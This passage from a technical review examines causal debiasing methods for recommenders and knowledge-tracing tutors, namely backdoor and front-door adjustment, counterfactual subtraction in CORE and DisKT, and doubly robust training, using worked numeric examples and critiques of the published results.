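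Wang and colleagues also found that the genre mix in DecRS's top 20 recommendations was closer to that of the user's own history than the mix Steck's method produced. They take this as evidence that DecRS removes the confounding. But averaging over everyone's histories should pull recommendations towards the average user's mix, and away from the history of someone with unusual tastes. If users' own histories still shape the scores, that would explain the closer match at least as well.

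Researchers could replace d̄ with an arbitrary constant, such as equal shares for all genres, and retrain the model. If the results stayed the same, the distribution of past clicks would not be contributing to the gain. A blend of two ordinary recommenders would also be a fairer baseline than a single one.

### Histories that nobody had

Using each user's own D in training would remove that problem but expose another. The adjustment formula needs P(Y | u, d) for every combination of u and d, so every value of the confounder must occur together with every value of the cause, a requirement called overlap, or positivity. But each user has only one history. If 6,000 users have 6,000 different histories, the data contain only 6,000 of the 36 million combinations of user and history.

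In the example with students, overlap holds because some students with U = 1 have weak records. Suppose instead that all students with strong records have U = 1 and all those with weak records have U = 0. The data then show a success rate of 0.8 for U = 1 with a strong record, but contain nothing about U = 1 with a weak record. If x is that unknown rate, the adjusted score for U = 1 is

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × x

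which could be anything from 0.4 to 0.9. For U = 0, it could be anything from 0.15 to 0.65. The effect of U could therefore lie anywhere between −0.25 and 0.75, and more data of the same kind would not narrow the range.

A neural network still outputs a number for a combination that is missing from its training data. That number depends on how the network extends the patterns in the data, so two networks that fit the data equally well can output different numbers.

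*Causal Inference in Recommender Systems* (2023), a survey, discusses the same requirement for recommenders that treat the item as the cause. Every user must have some chance of seeing every item, which many of the methods in the survey tacitly assume. The survey notes that these methods can't handle cases where, for example, some types of user never see some types of film. A service can fix this by occasionally showing people random items, but it can't randomize users' histories because they have already happened.

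Xu and colleagues accept that their method has to estimate quantities that the data do not determine. They argue that every recommender does this when it fills gaps from similar cases, and that a service could not recommend anything otherwise.

This is a good defence of predicting how a user will like a new film, since similar users have often seen it. It is weaker for unusual combinations of user and history. Training gives similar vectors to users with similar histories, so the users most similar to an action fan are other action fans. They provide little evidence about what the action fan's scores would be with a history of romances. The further a user's history is from the average, the more the model has to extrapolate, so it extrapolates most for atypical users.

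### Front-door adjustment

Backdoor adjustment also requires researchers to observe the confounder. In *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) object to a text classification method that uses this adjustment, noting that datasets usually don't record the confounders. In recommenders, some confounders are missing only because engineers leave out information that the service has, which Merkov and colleagues consider widespread. Others are harder to recover, because services rarely know users' moods or what advice users get from friends.

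One response is to estimate a substitute for the missing confounder. *The Deconfounded Recommender* (2018) does this to predict how a user would rate a film if they were made to watch it. It models which films each user chose to watch, uses that model to construct the substitute, and then adjusts for the substitute when predicting ratings.

Front-door adjustment takes another route. It uses a mediator M, through which the cause X affects the outcome Y. According to *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022), X must affect Y only through M, and the hidden confounder must not influence M except through X. The method estimates the effect of X on M and the effect of M on Y, then combines them:

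P(Y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) × Σ_x′ P(Y | x′, m) × P(x′)

The first factor needs no correction because nothing confounds X and M. The inner sum is a backdoor adjustment for the effect of M on Y, with X treated as the confounder.

Suppose half of a tutor's students open an optional lesson. Motivated students are more likely to open it and also more likely to answer the next question correctly, but the tutor doesn't record motivation. The lesson helps only by making a hint more likely to appear. The program shows the hint at random to 80% of students who opened the lesson and to 20% of the others. The success rates are

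| | Saw the hint | Did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the lesson | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Did not open it | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Students who opened the lesson succeed 76% of the time and the others 34%. The hint raises the success rate by 0.2 in both rows. Averaged over the two halves of the class, it is 0.65 with the hint and 0.45 without it. The front-door estimates are

- lesson: 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.61
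- no lesson: 0.2 × 0.65 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.49

The lesson's effect is therefore 0.12, and the rest of the raw gap of 0.42 comes from motivation, which nobody measured. But if students could ask for the hint, motivation would affect the mediator directly and the estimate would be wrong.

### Clicks and product features as mediators

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Hidden Confounding Effects for Causal Recommendation*, apply front-door adjustment to an item's features. Product quality, for example, can raise both the price and the ratings, so a recommender may learn that people like high prices. The mediator consists of how well the user's features match the item's and whether the user clicks. The outcome, which Zhu and colleagues call a "like", is what happens after the click, such as a purchase or a thumbs-up.

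Their model, HCR, splits the chance of a like into two factors, one for the mediator and one for the item's direct association with likes. The adjustment averages the second factor over all items. The result is the same for every item a user might see, so it can't affect the ranking. HCR leaves it out and ranks items by the predicted chance of a click multiplied by the first factor.

Zhu and colleagues trained on earlier clicks and tested on later likes from the video services TikTok and Kwai and the shopping site Taobao. They also tested a version that keeps the second factor and so makes no adjustment. The results for Recall@100 were

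| | Best rival method | HCR without adjustment | HCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 0.0318 | 0.0352 | 0.0355 |
| Kwai | 0.0282 | 0.0224 | 0.0291 |
| Taobao | 0.0444 | 0.0501 | 0.0516 |

The adjustment made a large difference on Kwai. On TikTok and Taobao, the unadjusted version already beat every competing method, so most of the gain seems to come from learning about clicks and likes together. With lists of 50 items instead of 100, the adjustment helped more on TikTok, raising recall from 0.0222 to 0.0244.

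HCR's relative gains over a model trained only on likes were larger for less active users. Those users already got better recommendations than active ones, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found on Amazon. Zhu and colleagues suggest that active users have more varied interests that change more over time.

The assumptions are doubtful in one of Zhu and colleagues' examples. They say that news of the COVID-19 pandemic led to more videos with face masks and drew viewers to videos about the pandemic. But news that draws viewers to a video probably affects their clicks as well as their likes. The hidden confounder would then influence the mediator directly, which front-door adjustment doesn't allow.

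Xu and colleagues use a product's fixed features, such as its brand and memory size, as a mediator that is harder for the user's mood or the weather to influence. Their method calculates a vector from the product's description to represent these features. To score a product, it takes a sample of 20 other products, estimates how much the user would like each one if it had the scored product's features, and averages the estimates.

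On the ordinary test, the method reached an nDCG@5 of 0.174 for electronics, compared with 0.159 for DecRS and 0.146 for matrix factorization. A version with the same product descriptions but no adjustment reached 0.139, so the descriptions alone don't explain the gain. The method also did best on simulated data with hidden confounders, scoring 0.144 compared with 0.120 for matrix factorization. The simulated data followed the causal graph the method assumes, so this result shows that the method can work when its assumptions hold.

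The method is sensitive to the weights in its average, which should reflect the probability that the user comes across each product. With 10 sampled products on the rebalanced electronics test, it scored 0.085 with its usual weights but 0.034 with equal weights. A service that estimated these probabilities badly could lose most of the benefit.

### When the mediator is part of the model

Zhang and colleagues apply front-door adjustment to the user's history, with the user representation as the mediator. They argue that the representation meets the front-door conditions because a recommender uses the history only through it. The history does affect the model's score only through the representation, but the outcome in their causal graph is the user's next action, which the user's past can also affect in other ways.

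Front-door adjustment also has an overlap problem. To separate the mediator's effect from that of the cause, the same history must sometimes lead to different values of the mediator, but an ordinary recommender always turns the same history into the same vector. Zhang and colleagues therefore train several teacher models on different groups of users, so that each teacher produces its own vector for a given history. They average the predictions over these vectors and over other users' histories, and train the final model to match the result.

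The differences between the vectors reflect how the teachers were trained, not chance events in the user's life, so it is unclear what causal effect the average represents. Averaging still seems to help. On data from the payment service Alipay, the full method reached an nDCG@10 of 0.278, compared with 0.224 without the front-door part. It reached only 0.229 when the teachers were trained on random groups of users, so the teachers need to specialise in different kinds of user.

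However, combining several models can improve recommendations without causal adjustment. EnsCTR, which combines the same teachers without a causal graph, achieved a little over half of the gain in top-five recommendations that Zhang and colleagues' full method achieved on MovieLens. But EnsCTR widened the measured gap between user groups by about 30%, while the full method nearly closed it. The way Zhang and colleagues combine the teachers therefore seems to matter for users whom the original model served badly, even if it does not estimate the causal effect of those users' histories.

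## Subtracting the biased part of a score with counterfactuals

Counterfactual subtraction needs only the model, so unlike backdoor adjustment, it doesn't require evidence about combinations of user and history that never occurred. It scores a case twice, the second time with part of the input blanked out, and subtracts the second score from the first. If the second score reflects only the shortcut, the difference should reflect everything else. Cui and colleagues use this method to remove the influence of a question's usual answer. Zhou and colleagues build a version of it into their model, DisKT, to remove the influence of a student's own past success rates.

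### Total, direct and indirect effects

The method borrows from mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a cause among the paths it takes. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first presented in 2001) gives the example of a birth-control pill that may cause blood clots. Pregnancy also makes clots more likely, so the pill indirectly lowers the risk by preventing pregnancies. The pill's direct effect is the part that does not go through pregnancy, which is called the mediator.

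Let the cause X be x with the treatment and x* without it. M_x is the value that the mediator takes when X = x, and Y(x, m) is the outcome when X = x and the mediator is m. Then

- total effect = Y(x, M_x) − Y(x*, M_x*)
- natural direct effect = Y(x, M_x*) − Y(x*, M_x*)
- natural indirect effect = Y(x*, M_x) − Y(x*, M_x*)

Suppose that a lesson always leads a student to practise, and that students never practise without it. The chance of answering the next question correctly would be

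| | No practice | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Lesson | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The total effect of the lesson is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. The natural direct effect is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, and the natural indirect effect is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. These add up to only 0.3, because practice helps more after the lesson. The remaining 0.2 comes from combining the lesson with practice, and a researcher who wants the parts to add up to the total has to assign it to either the direct or the indirect effect.

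Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2014), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, define a "total" version of each effect that includes this remainder:

- total indirect effect = Y(x, M_x) − Y(x, M_x*) = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4
- total direct effect = Y(x, M_x) − Y(x*, M_x) = 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3

The total effect of 0.5 then splits into either 0.1 + 0.4 or 0.3 + 0.2. A contrast is direct if the mediator has the same value in both of its terms, and indirect if the cause has the same value in both.

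*Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie in which a drug activates a protein and then attacks a disease together with it. Neither the drug nor the protein works alone, so the natural direct and indirect effects are both zero, even though the drug cures patients. Subtracting the natural direct effect from the total effect would leave the whole effect and credit the entire cure to the path through the protein.

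### Green bananas

*Counterfactual VQA* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) applied these definitions to models that answer questions about pictures. Such a model learns that bananas are usually yellow, and may answer "yellow" even when the picture shows green ones. Suppose the question alone gives "yellow" a score of 0.8 and "green" 0.1, while the question and picture together give 0.5 and 0.4. Simply subtracting the question-only scores leaves −0.3 for yellow and 0.3 for green, so the model answers "green".

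Niu and colleagues want to keep some of what the question contributes, since the words "what color" narrow the possible answers to colours. Their method raised the accuracy of a standard model from 39.7% to 49.7% on a test in which the common answers differed from those in training. On a dataset without such a change, accuracy rose from 63.5% to 63.7%.

This method's final scores only have to rank possible answers to one question, so it does little harm that they are not probabilities. A tutor, however, compares a student's chances on different questions and often needs the probability itself to decide what the student should do next.

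### How CORE scores a student

CORE, the method of Cui and colleagues, adapts this design to knowledge tracing. It has three branches, each of which produces a number:

- R_s, from the student's record alone
- R_q, from the question alone
- R_k, from the match between student and question, which comes from an existing model such as that of Piech and colleagues (DKT)

With σ for the function that squeezes a number into the range from 0 to 1, the combined score is

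log σ(R_s + R_q + R_k)

CORE then calculates what the score would be without the student. A network can't process an empty input, so CORE replaces both R_s and R_k with a single learned number, p. The final output is

log σ(R_s + R_q + R_k) − log σ(R_q + 2p)

The debiased score is the total effect of the student and question minus the natural direct effect of the question. The student's record still affects it, both directly and through its match with the question.

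Training minimises the usual log loss on the combined score, plus a separate log loss on the question branch. The separate loss matters because the combined score depends only on the sum of the three numbers. A sum of 0.5 could consist of 2 for the question and −1.5 for the rest, or of 1 and −0.5. Both give the same forecast, but with p = 0 the output would be −0.35 in the first case and −0.16 in the second. The separate loss pushes σ(R_q) towards the question's actual success rate.

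Another loss adjusts only p, so that predictions without the student don't differ too much from predictions with the student. Cui and colleagues worry that one of the two terms in the subtraction would otherwise dominate.

Taken literally, the published loss applies σ to a combined score that is already log σ of the sum. If a is σ of the sum, the result is a/(1 + a), which can't exceed 0.5, so the model could never match a success rate of 80%, for example. The released code may handle this differently.

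### An easy question and a hard one

Suppose that p = 0, and that a weak student faces an easy question while a strong student faces a hard one.

| | Weak student, easy question | Strong student, hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Question part, R_q | 2 | −2 |
| Student and match parts, R_s + R_k | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Score with the student | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Score from the question alone | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| CORE's output | −0.35 | 1.15 |

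The weak student has the higher score before the subtraction, but the strong student has the higher score after it. The outputs are logarithms of ratios: ln(0.62/0.88) = −0.35 for the weak student and ln(0.38/0.12) = 1.15 for the strong student. They measure how much the student changes the forecast for the question.

The new order better reflects what the two students know. But if the original scores were well calibrated, the weak student is still more likely to answer correctly. Mapping the outputs back into the range 0 to 1 gives 0.41 and 0.76, which are not the students' chances of success either. A tutor that used these numbers to choose exercises would give the strong student a question they will probably get wrong.

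The order also depends on p. With p = 2, the question-only scores rise to 0.998 and 0.88, and the outputs become −0.47 and −0.85, so the weak student is ahead again. Besides standing in for the missing student, p controls how much CORE subtracts, from almost nothing when p is high to nearly the whole question part when p is very low.

### Popular items

Wei, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Reasoning for Eliminating Popularity Bias in Recommender System*, use the same idea to keep recommenders from favouring popular items. Their model multiplies three factors: how well the item matches the user, how popular the item is, and how readily the user clicks on things in general. For the counterfactual score, a constant c replaces the match. The difference is

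(match − c) × popularity × user's readiness to click

Suppose the user's factor is 1. A popular item has a match of 0.5 and a popularity of 0.9, and an obscure item has a match of 1.0 and a popularity of 0.4. The ordinary scores are 0.45 and 0.40, so the popular item ranks first. With c = 0.4, the scores become 0.09 and 0.24, and the obscure item ranks first.

This removes only part of popularity's effect. If both items had a match of 1.0, their corrected scores would be 0.54 and 0.24, so the popular one would still rank higher. Popularity lowers an item's score only when the match is below c. Wei and colleagues write that the correction is larger for users who click readily, but the user's factor multiplies all of that user's scores equally, so it can't change their order.

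Both CORE and this recommender correct for the item, not for the user's history. CORE subtracts the question's part, which makes its output depend more on the student's record. That suits a model that underuses the record, but a model that already gives past success too much weight needs the opposite correction.

### What CORE gains and loses

Cui and colleagues tested CORE on their rebalanced tests, in which each question has as many right answers as wrong ones. With DKT as the match branch, the accuracy of the full method and of versions with parts missing was

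| | ASSISTments 2009 | ASSISTments 2017 | EdNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DKT alone | 58.4% | 61.0% | 51.4% |
| Three branches, no subtraction | 62.2% | 61.7% | 52.3% |
| CORE without the question's own loss | 62.7% | 61.6% | 53.6% |
| CORE with p fixed at 0 | 63.8% | 64.3% | 55.2% |
| Full CORE | 64.2% | 65.2% | 55.7% |

The average gain over DKT was 4.8 percentage points. It was smaller for two stronger models, at 2.1 points for DKVMN and 2.2 points for AKT.

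Subtraction accounts for about a third of the gain in accuracy on the 2009 data and about four-fifths on the 2017 data and EdNet. It accounts for less of the gain in AUC, just over a quarter on the 2009 data and about half on the other two datasets. The rest comes from adding the branches. Cui and colleagues suggest that the student branch captures individual differences that DKT misses. The separate vectors for individual questions may also help, since Dang and colleagues found that AKT's advantage over other models came from question difficulties.

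CORE helped most on questions where over 80% of the answers had the same result, raising DKT's accuracy on them by 8.6 points on the 2009 data. This fits the explanation that CORE removes the influence of each question's usual result, but any method that ignores the usual result has an advantage on a test where that result doesn't help with prediction.

Cui and colleagues also show predictions for three individual students. One of them faced a question that most students get wrong, but had recently answered several questions on the same topic correctly. DKT predicted a wrong answer, while CORE correctly predicted a right one. The example illustrates the purpose of the method, but three selected students can't show how often CORE predicts a right answer when the student gets the question wrong.

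Zhou and colleagues later tested CORE on 11 datasets without rebalancing them, using AKT as the match branch. CORE's accuracy and AUC were both lower than plain AKT's on all 11, with AUC lower by 0.008 to 0.057. This is as expected from the example of the weak and strong students, because question difficulty helps to predict ordinary answers and CORE subtracts part of it.

### Subtraction inside DisKT

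Zhou and colleagues criticise CORE for ignoring the different errors that models make about weak and strong students, as well as the effects of guesses and slips. In their causal graph, a student's past success rates distort the score through M, the model's vector for the student's knowledge of each topic. They want to keep the direct path from the student's answers to the score and remove the path through M. To avoid scoring every case twice, DisKT does the subtraction within a single network:

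1. It converts each past question and answer into a vector that reflects the topic, the question's difficulty and the result. A transformer, a type of network that weighs past answers by their relevance, combines these vectors into a summary, H.
2. It makes one copy of the record with the wrong answers masked and another with the right answers masked. These copies produce the vectors H⁺, for what the student is familiar with, and H⁻, for what the student is unfamiliar with.
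3. It calculates X = H − (H⁺ + H⁻).
4. A final network takes X minus the question's difficulty, the difference H⁺ − H⁻, and the question's vector, and outputs a probability.

Zhou and colleagues argue that a record of only right or only wrong answers gives little information about how a student's knowledge changes, so H⁺ and H⁻ should mostly reflect the historical distribution. DisKT trains with the usual log loss plus a term that pushes the encodings of right and wrong answers apart. The subtraction happens before the final network, so the output is still a probability, unlike CORE's.

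DisKT also tries to discount guesses and slips when it calculates H⁺ and H⁻. For each past answer, it looks up how often students get that result on the topic. If students get the topic right 80% of the time, this value is 0.8 for a right answer and 0.2 for a wrong one. DisKT multiplies the value by a random number that represents the chance that the student was not guessing or careless. If the product is below the average for the student's earlier answers, DisKT treats the answer as a probable guess or slip.

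This could be a problem for weak students, because a wrong answer on an easy topic is important evidence about them. A student who often fails easy topics has a low moving average, so DisKT will accept more of these failures as genuine. But if the random numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, DisKT would still flag about half of the wrong answers of a student who had failed every question on equally easy topics.

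According to the published formula, however, the discount is small. If an answer's ordinary attention weight is a, flagging it multiplies its new weight by e^−a relative to unflagged answers. DisKT uses the last 100 answers, so if attention is spread evenly, each has a weight of 0.01 and a flagged answer still counts 99% as much as an unflagged one. Even an answer that had all the attention would keep 37% of the weight of an unflagged one.

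The formula also gives all unflagged answers the same weight, however relevant they are to the next question. H⁺ and H⁻ are therefore close to simple averages of the student's successes and failures, and resemble the counts in Performance Factors Analysis.

### Results on 11 datasets

Zhou and colleagues compared DisKT with 16 other models. It had the highest AUC and accuracy on every dataset. The AUCs were

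| Dataset | AKT | CORE with AKT | Best rival | DisKT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments 2009 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 0.771 | 0.792 |
| Algebra 2005 | 0.793 | 0.758 | 0.793 | 0.803 |
| Algebra 2006 | 0.774 | 0.751 | 0.774 | 0.785 |
| Engineering statics | 0.800 | 0.789 | 0.800 | 0.809 |
| EdNet | 0.700 | 0.670 | 0.705 | 0.738 |
| Probability | 0.738 | 0.729 | 0.744 | 0.773 |
| Linux | 0.823 | 0.784 | 0.825 | 0.862 |
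| Computational thinking | 0.799 | 0.742 | 0.800 | 0.832 |
| Databases | 0.826 | 0.784 | 0.837 | 0.877 |
| Spanish | 0.839 | 0.827 | 0.841 | 0.853 |
| Geography | 0.726 | 0.714 | 0.729 | 0.763 |

The average gain over the best competing method was about 0.024. This is substantial for knowledge tracing, where the leading competing methods on a dataset often differ by less than 0.01. Gains in accuracy were smaller on most datasets, ranging from 0.3 to 2.7 percentage points.

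These tests are not rebalanced, so a method that removed useful information about students should do worse on them, as CORE did when it removed information about questions. DisKT does well on them, so it may not be removing anything.

### Which component earns the gain?

Zhou and colleagues tested DisKT with parts removed one at a time, but only on the subsets of EdNet with the lowest and highest success rates. Without the subtraction, performance fell slightly on the low subset and sharply on the high one. Without the discount for guesses and slips, it fell by a similar amount on both. The final network adapts item response theory, a standard way of comparing a student's ability with a question's difficulty. Replacing this network with a conventional version caused a significant drop, and removing it caused a larger one. On the low subset, at least, the final network seems to matter more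 than the subtraction.

That network receives H⁺ − H⁻, which directly compares the student's successes and failures. The student's history therefore affects the score again just after DisKT has supposedly subtracted it. In an example from the ASSISTments data, a student's familiar abilities had a value of 0.72 and the unfamiliar ones 0.32. DisKT gave a 67% chance of a correct answer, and Zhou and colleagues explain that the student's strength in familiar abilities justified the higher score. Using past success as evidence is reasonable, but it does not remove the influence of that success on the score.

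The minus sign in X = H − (H⁺ + H⁻) does not guarantee that DisKT removes the history. DisKT passes both masked copies through a trainable layer before subtracting them. If this layer reversed the sign of its output, and the final network reversed the sign it applies to H⁺ − H⁻, a model with X = H + (H⁺ + H⁻) could make exactly the same predictions. The ordinary log loss therefore does not favor a version that removes the history over one that adds it.

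Leaving out H⁺ + H⁻ altogether is different, because the final network then loses a summary of how the student has done. That loss could explain why DisKT did worse without the subtraction. To test this, researchers could retrain DisKT with a plus sign in place of the minus sign. If the results stayed the same, the improvement would come from the extra summary, not from subtracting a bias. They could also give AKT a running average of each student's right and wrong answers and see how much of DisKT's advantage over it remained.

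The evidence about guesses and slips has the same weakness as the earlier count of DKT's wrong predictions, because it shows which way the model errs rather than how often students guess. When DisKT was wrong about hard topics in the low subset, the student had answered correctly 75% of the time, compared with 94% without the discount.

Researchers can subtract a known influence if they estimate it explicitly. In *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models*, Chaibub Neto (2020) did this with coloured images of handwritten digits. The colour matched the label in 98% of the training images. After training the network, Chaibub Neto used linear regression to estimate how much each learned feature depended on the colour and how much on the label, then subtracted only the colour's share.

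As the share of test images whose colour matched the label fell, down to 10%, the adjusted model stayed accurate while the ordinary one got much worse. When the share stayed at 98%, the adjusted model was less accurate than the ordinary one because colour still helped predict the label. To check whether the adjustment had worked, Chaibub Neto measured the correlation between colour and prediction among images with the same label. It was close to zero.

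A similar check on DisKT would compare the scores of students who gave the same answer to a question but had different past success rates. If the scores still rose with past success, the subtraction would not have removed its influence. The scores could still be right, because even a perfect forecast of a noisy answer should depend on past success.

### An indirect effect that is direct

The names Zhou and colleagues give their effects add to the confusion. They write s for the student's answers, m for the vector M and an asterisk for a blank value, and they say that DisKT should keep the "total indirect effect".

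Y(s, m) − Y(s*, m)

for a given question. The mediator is m in both halves, so by the definitions in Daniel and colleagues this is a total direct effect. In the example of the lesson and practice, it corresponds to 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, while the total indirect effect is 0.4. Zhou and colleagues also describe Y(s*, m) − Y(s*, m*) as a natural direct effect of M. As part of the effect of the student's answers, it is the natural indirect effect, because only the mediator changes.

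DisKT is meant to keep the direct path and remove the path through M, and its formula does this by holding M fixed. In DisKT's graph, this also blocks the influence of the historical distribution, which reaches the score only through the student's answers and M. But the formula's name, "total indirect effect", is misleading, because taken literally it means that DisKT keeps the path through M.

The formula also differs from the intervention that Zhou and colleagues describe. M depends on the student's answers, so setting them to a blank value would change M too. To calculate Y(s*, m), the model has to use blank answers on the direct path and the real answers on the path to M. This is a legitimate counterfactual, and all natural effects involve something like it. DisKT doesn't calculate it exactly, since it subtracts vectors that come from masked records.

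### What would a missing student answer?

It is hard to say what counterfactual these methods describe when they blank out an input. CORE's second score is supposed to show what the response would be if the question were present without the student or the student's knowledge, but without a student there would be no response. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) argues that a natural direct effect has empirical meaning only if it is clear how someone could carry out the intervention. Some such effects pass this test. In Pearl's hiring example, hiding an applicant's gender from the employer would block its direct effect while leaving its effect through qualifications, but no comparable policy removes a student from an answer.

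The counterfactual concerns the model's score, not the student. Pearl notes that measuring natural effects in people would generally require testing the same person with and without the treatment, which is rarely possible. But an engineer can run a model twice on the same case, changing one input and holding everything else fixed. The difference between the two scores is exactly the effect of that change on the model's output, and debiasing aims to change what the model does.

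Even if the reply works for claims about the score, it does not justify calling the difference a measure of what the student knows. The difference also depends on what replaces the missing input, as the example with p = 2 showed. Niu and colleagues assume that a model with no information guesses at random, by analogy with a person who doesn't know the answer. CORE instead learns p from the data, but its training objective only keeps two sets of predictions close together, so p need not represent any particular kind of student.

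A more meaningful replacement would be an average student. Wei and colleagues describe the mean user and item vectors as typical reference values, although their scoring formula uses a tuned constant instead. For a tutor, averaging the model's scores for a question over many real students would be better, since the score for an average vector may differ from the average score. This average should be close to the question's actual success rate, which researchers can check.

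If that average were 0.88 for the easy question in the example, the weak student's score of 0.62 would be 26 percentage points below it. A teacher could use this gap to see that the student is struggling compared with others. The tutor would still need the 0.62 score to choose the next exercise.

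## Reweighting, propensity correction and group-robust training

Backdoor adjustment and counterfactual subtraction both start from a causal graph of the user's past success, but other remedies don't need one. Some correct for answers missing from the records, and others try to protect users who are rare in them. These remedies need other information, such as the probability that the system recorded each answer or a label for each user's group.

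### Weighting answers by propensity

Inverse propensity weighting deals with selective recording by giving each recorded answer a weight of one divided by its propensity. An answer with a propensity of 0.1 stands for ten answers, itself and nine similar ones that never entered the data. Let e be the quantity to average, such as the result of an answer or the model's loss on it. Let o be 1 if the system recorded the answer and 0 otherwise, and let p be the propensity. Over n possible answers, the estimate is

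(1/n) × Σ (o / p) × e

Since o equals 1 with probability p, the ratio o/p is 1 on average, and each possible answer contributes e on average.

In the earlier example of 200 students, the tutor gave a hard exercise to 90 of the 100 strong students, of whom 54 got it right, and to 10 of the 100 weak students, of whom 2 got it right. The recorded success rate was 56%. With propensities of 0.9 and 0.1, the weighted estimate is

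(54/0.9 + 2/0.1) / 200 = (60 + 20) / 200 = 0.40

which is the success rate if all 200 students had tried the exercise. Backdoor adjustment gives the same result if the exercise is the cause and the student's strength is the confounder.

The estimate is fragile because two answers from weak students account for a quarter of it. One more correct answer from a weak student would raise it to 0.45. If the designers assumed a propensity of 0.2 instead of 0.1 for weak students, it would fall to 0.35. If the tutor never gave weak students the exercise, there would be no answers from them to weight.

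Weighting also fails if an answer's chance of being recorded depends on the answer itself. In another earlier example, a student would get 15 of 50 hard questions right but skips 25 that they know they would get wrong. The system records the other 25 answers, so a propensity based only on the topic is 0.5 for all 50. Each recorded answer then gets a weight of 2, which leaves the estimated success rate at 60%, although the true rate is 30%. The correct propensities are 1 for right answers and 10/35 for wrong ones, but nobody can estimate them without knowing how the student would have done on the skipped questions.

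Recommenders have even less data for each user and item. *Debiased Recommendation with User Feature Balancing* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2022) argues that propensities estimated from such sparse records are unreliable and make training unstable. Its method instead adjusts the user representations until they have the same distribution for every item's audience, meaning the people who encountered that item. The proof behind the method assumes that the adjustment is reversible. But a reversible adjustment can't make two different distributions identical, so full balance requires discarding information. For example, if only horror fans have seen horror films, full balance would remove their taste for horror from the representations.

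### Two chances to be right

The doubly robust estimator adds a second model, which guesses e for every possible answer, including those that are missing. If ê is the guess, the estimate is

(1/n) × Σ [ ê + (o / p) × (e − ê) ]

The estimate starts from the second model's predictions and uses the recorded answers to correct them. Suppose the model predicts a success rate of 0.6 for strong students, which is correct, and 0.3 for weak ones, which is 0.1 too high. The starting value is 0.45. The model predicts three correct answers from the ten recorded weak students, but they gave only two. Dividing this difference of −1 by 0.1, the probability that a weak student's answer is recorded, gives a correction of −10 answers, or −0.05 when averaged over all 200. The corrected estimate is again 0.40.

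| | Weak students' propensity correct (0.1) | Propensity wrong (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Doubly robust, correct guess (0.2) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Doubly robust, wrong guess (0.3) | 0.40 | 0.425 |

The estimate is therefore correct on average if either model is right. If both are wrong, its error is the average of (p / p̂ − 1) × (e − ê), where p̂ is the estimated propensity. This product is small when both mistakes are small. Chance is still a problem, since one extra correct answer from a weak student moves the doubly robust estimate by 0.05 too.

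### Doubly robust training for knowledge tracing

Zhan and colleagues use this estimator to train knowledge tracing models, in a method called TSDR (Temporal Smoothness Doubly Robust). One extra network estimates each topic's propensity at each step from a representation of the student. Another predicts the main model's loss on each topic. Training then minimises the doubly robust estimate of the main model's average loss over all topics, not just those the student practised.

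The weights can be very large. If each question covers one topic, the propensities at each step add up to 1, so with 247 topics they average 0.004 and a typical weight is in the hundreds. Zhan and colleagues' theory includes an error term that grows with the square of (e − ê)/p̂. To stabilise the guessed losses, they penalise sudden changes in the hidden vector of the network that produces them, reasoning that people acquire skills gradually.

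Adding TSDR to six models, each tested on nine datasets, raised AUC in 52 of the 54 comparisons, by about 0.010 on average.

| Dataset | AKT | AKT with TSDR | DisKT | DisKT with TSDR | Average gain, six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.735 | 0.772 | 0.762 | 0.787 | 0.023 |
| ASSISTments 2017 | 0.684 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.732 | 0.018 |
| Geography | 0.713 | 0.721 | 0.728 | 0.735 | 0.011 |
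| Spanish | 0.797 | 0.803 | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.011 |
| Algebra 2005 | 0.770 | 0.780 | 0.777 | 0.786 | 0.010 |
| Computational thinking | 0.791 | 0.796 | 0.799 | 0.804 | 0.006 |
| EdNet | 0.687 | 0.694 | 0.727 | 0.724 | 0.005 |
| Linux | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.827 | 0.828 | 0.003 |
| Databases | 0.806 | 0.808 | 0.813 | 0.816 | 0.002 |

Zhan and colleagues suggest that EdNet gained little because it makes students complete questions in bundles, which leaves less room for selection.

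The gains probably do not come from correcting selection. The test answers went through the same selection as the training answers, so the test does not measure how well a model predicts answers to skipped questions. Zhan and colleagues also simulated data in which they controlled how often students skipped questions that were very hard or very easy for them. TSDR raised AUC by an average of 0.013 when skipping was most selective and by 0.014 when nobody skipped anything. They attribute the gain without skipping to regularisation, meaning that the extra network keeps the main model from overfitting. This would also explain the other gains.

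Their tests of individual components support this. On the probability data, the doubly robust loss alone raised AUC by an average of 0.002 across DKT, AKT and three other models. Training the networks jointly brought the gain to 0.016, and adding the smoothness penalty brought it to 0.023.

Theory also suggests that the weighting should help little. TSDR assumes that the chance of recording an answer depends only on the student's representation and the topic, which the main model already receives as inputs. Among students with the same representation, recorded and missing answers on a topic would then have the same success rate, so unweighted training would already target the right probability. In the hard-exercise example, a model that can identify the strong students learns 54/90 = 0.6 for them and 2/10 = 0.2 for the rest without any weights. Weighting helps mainly when a model is too simple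 to fit all students.

The study also tested DisKT independently. The SparseKT model uses only the most relevant past answers and makes no causal correction, yet without TSDR it had a higher AUC than DisKT on five of the nine datasets.

### Matching predictions on similar exercises

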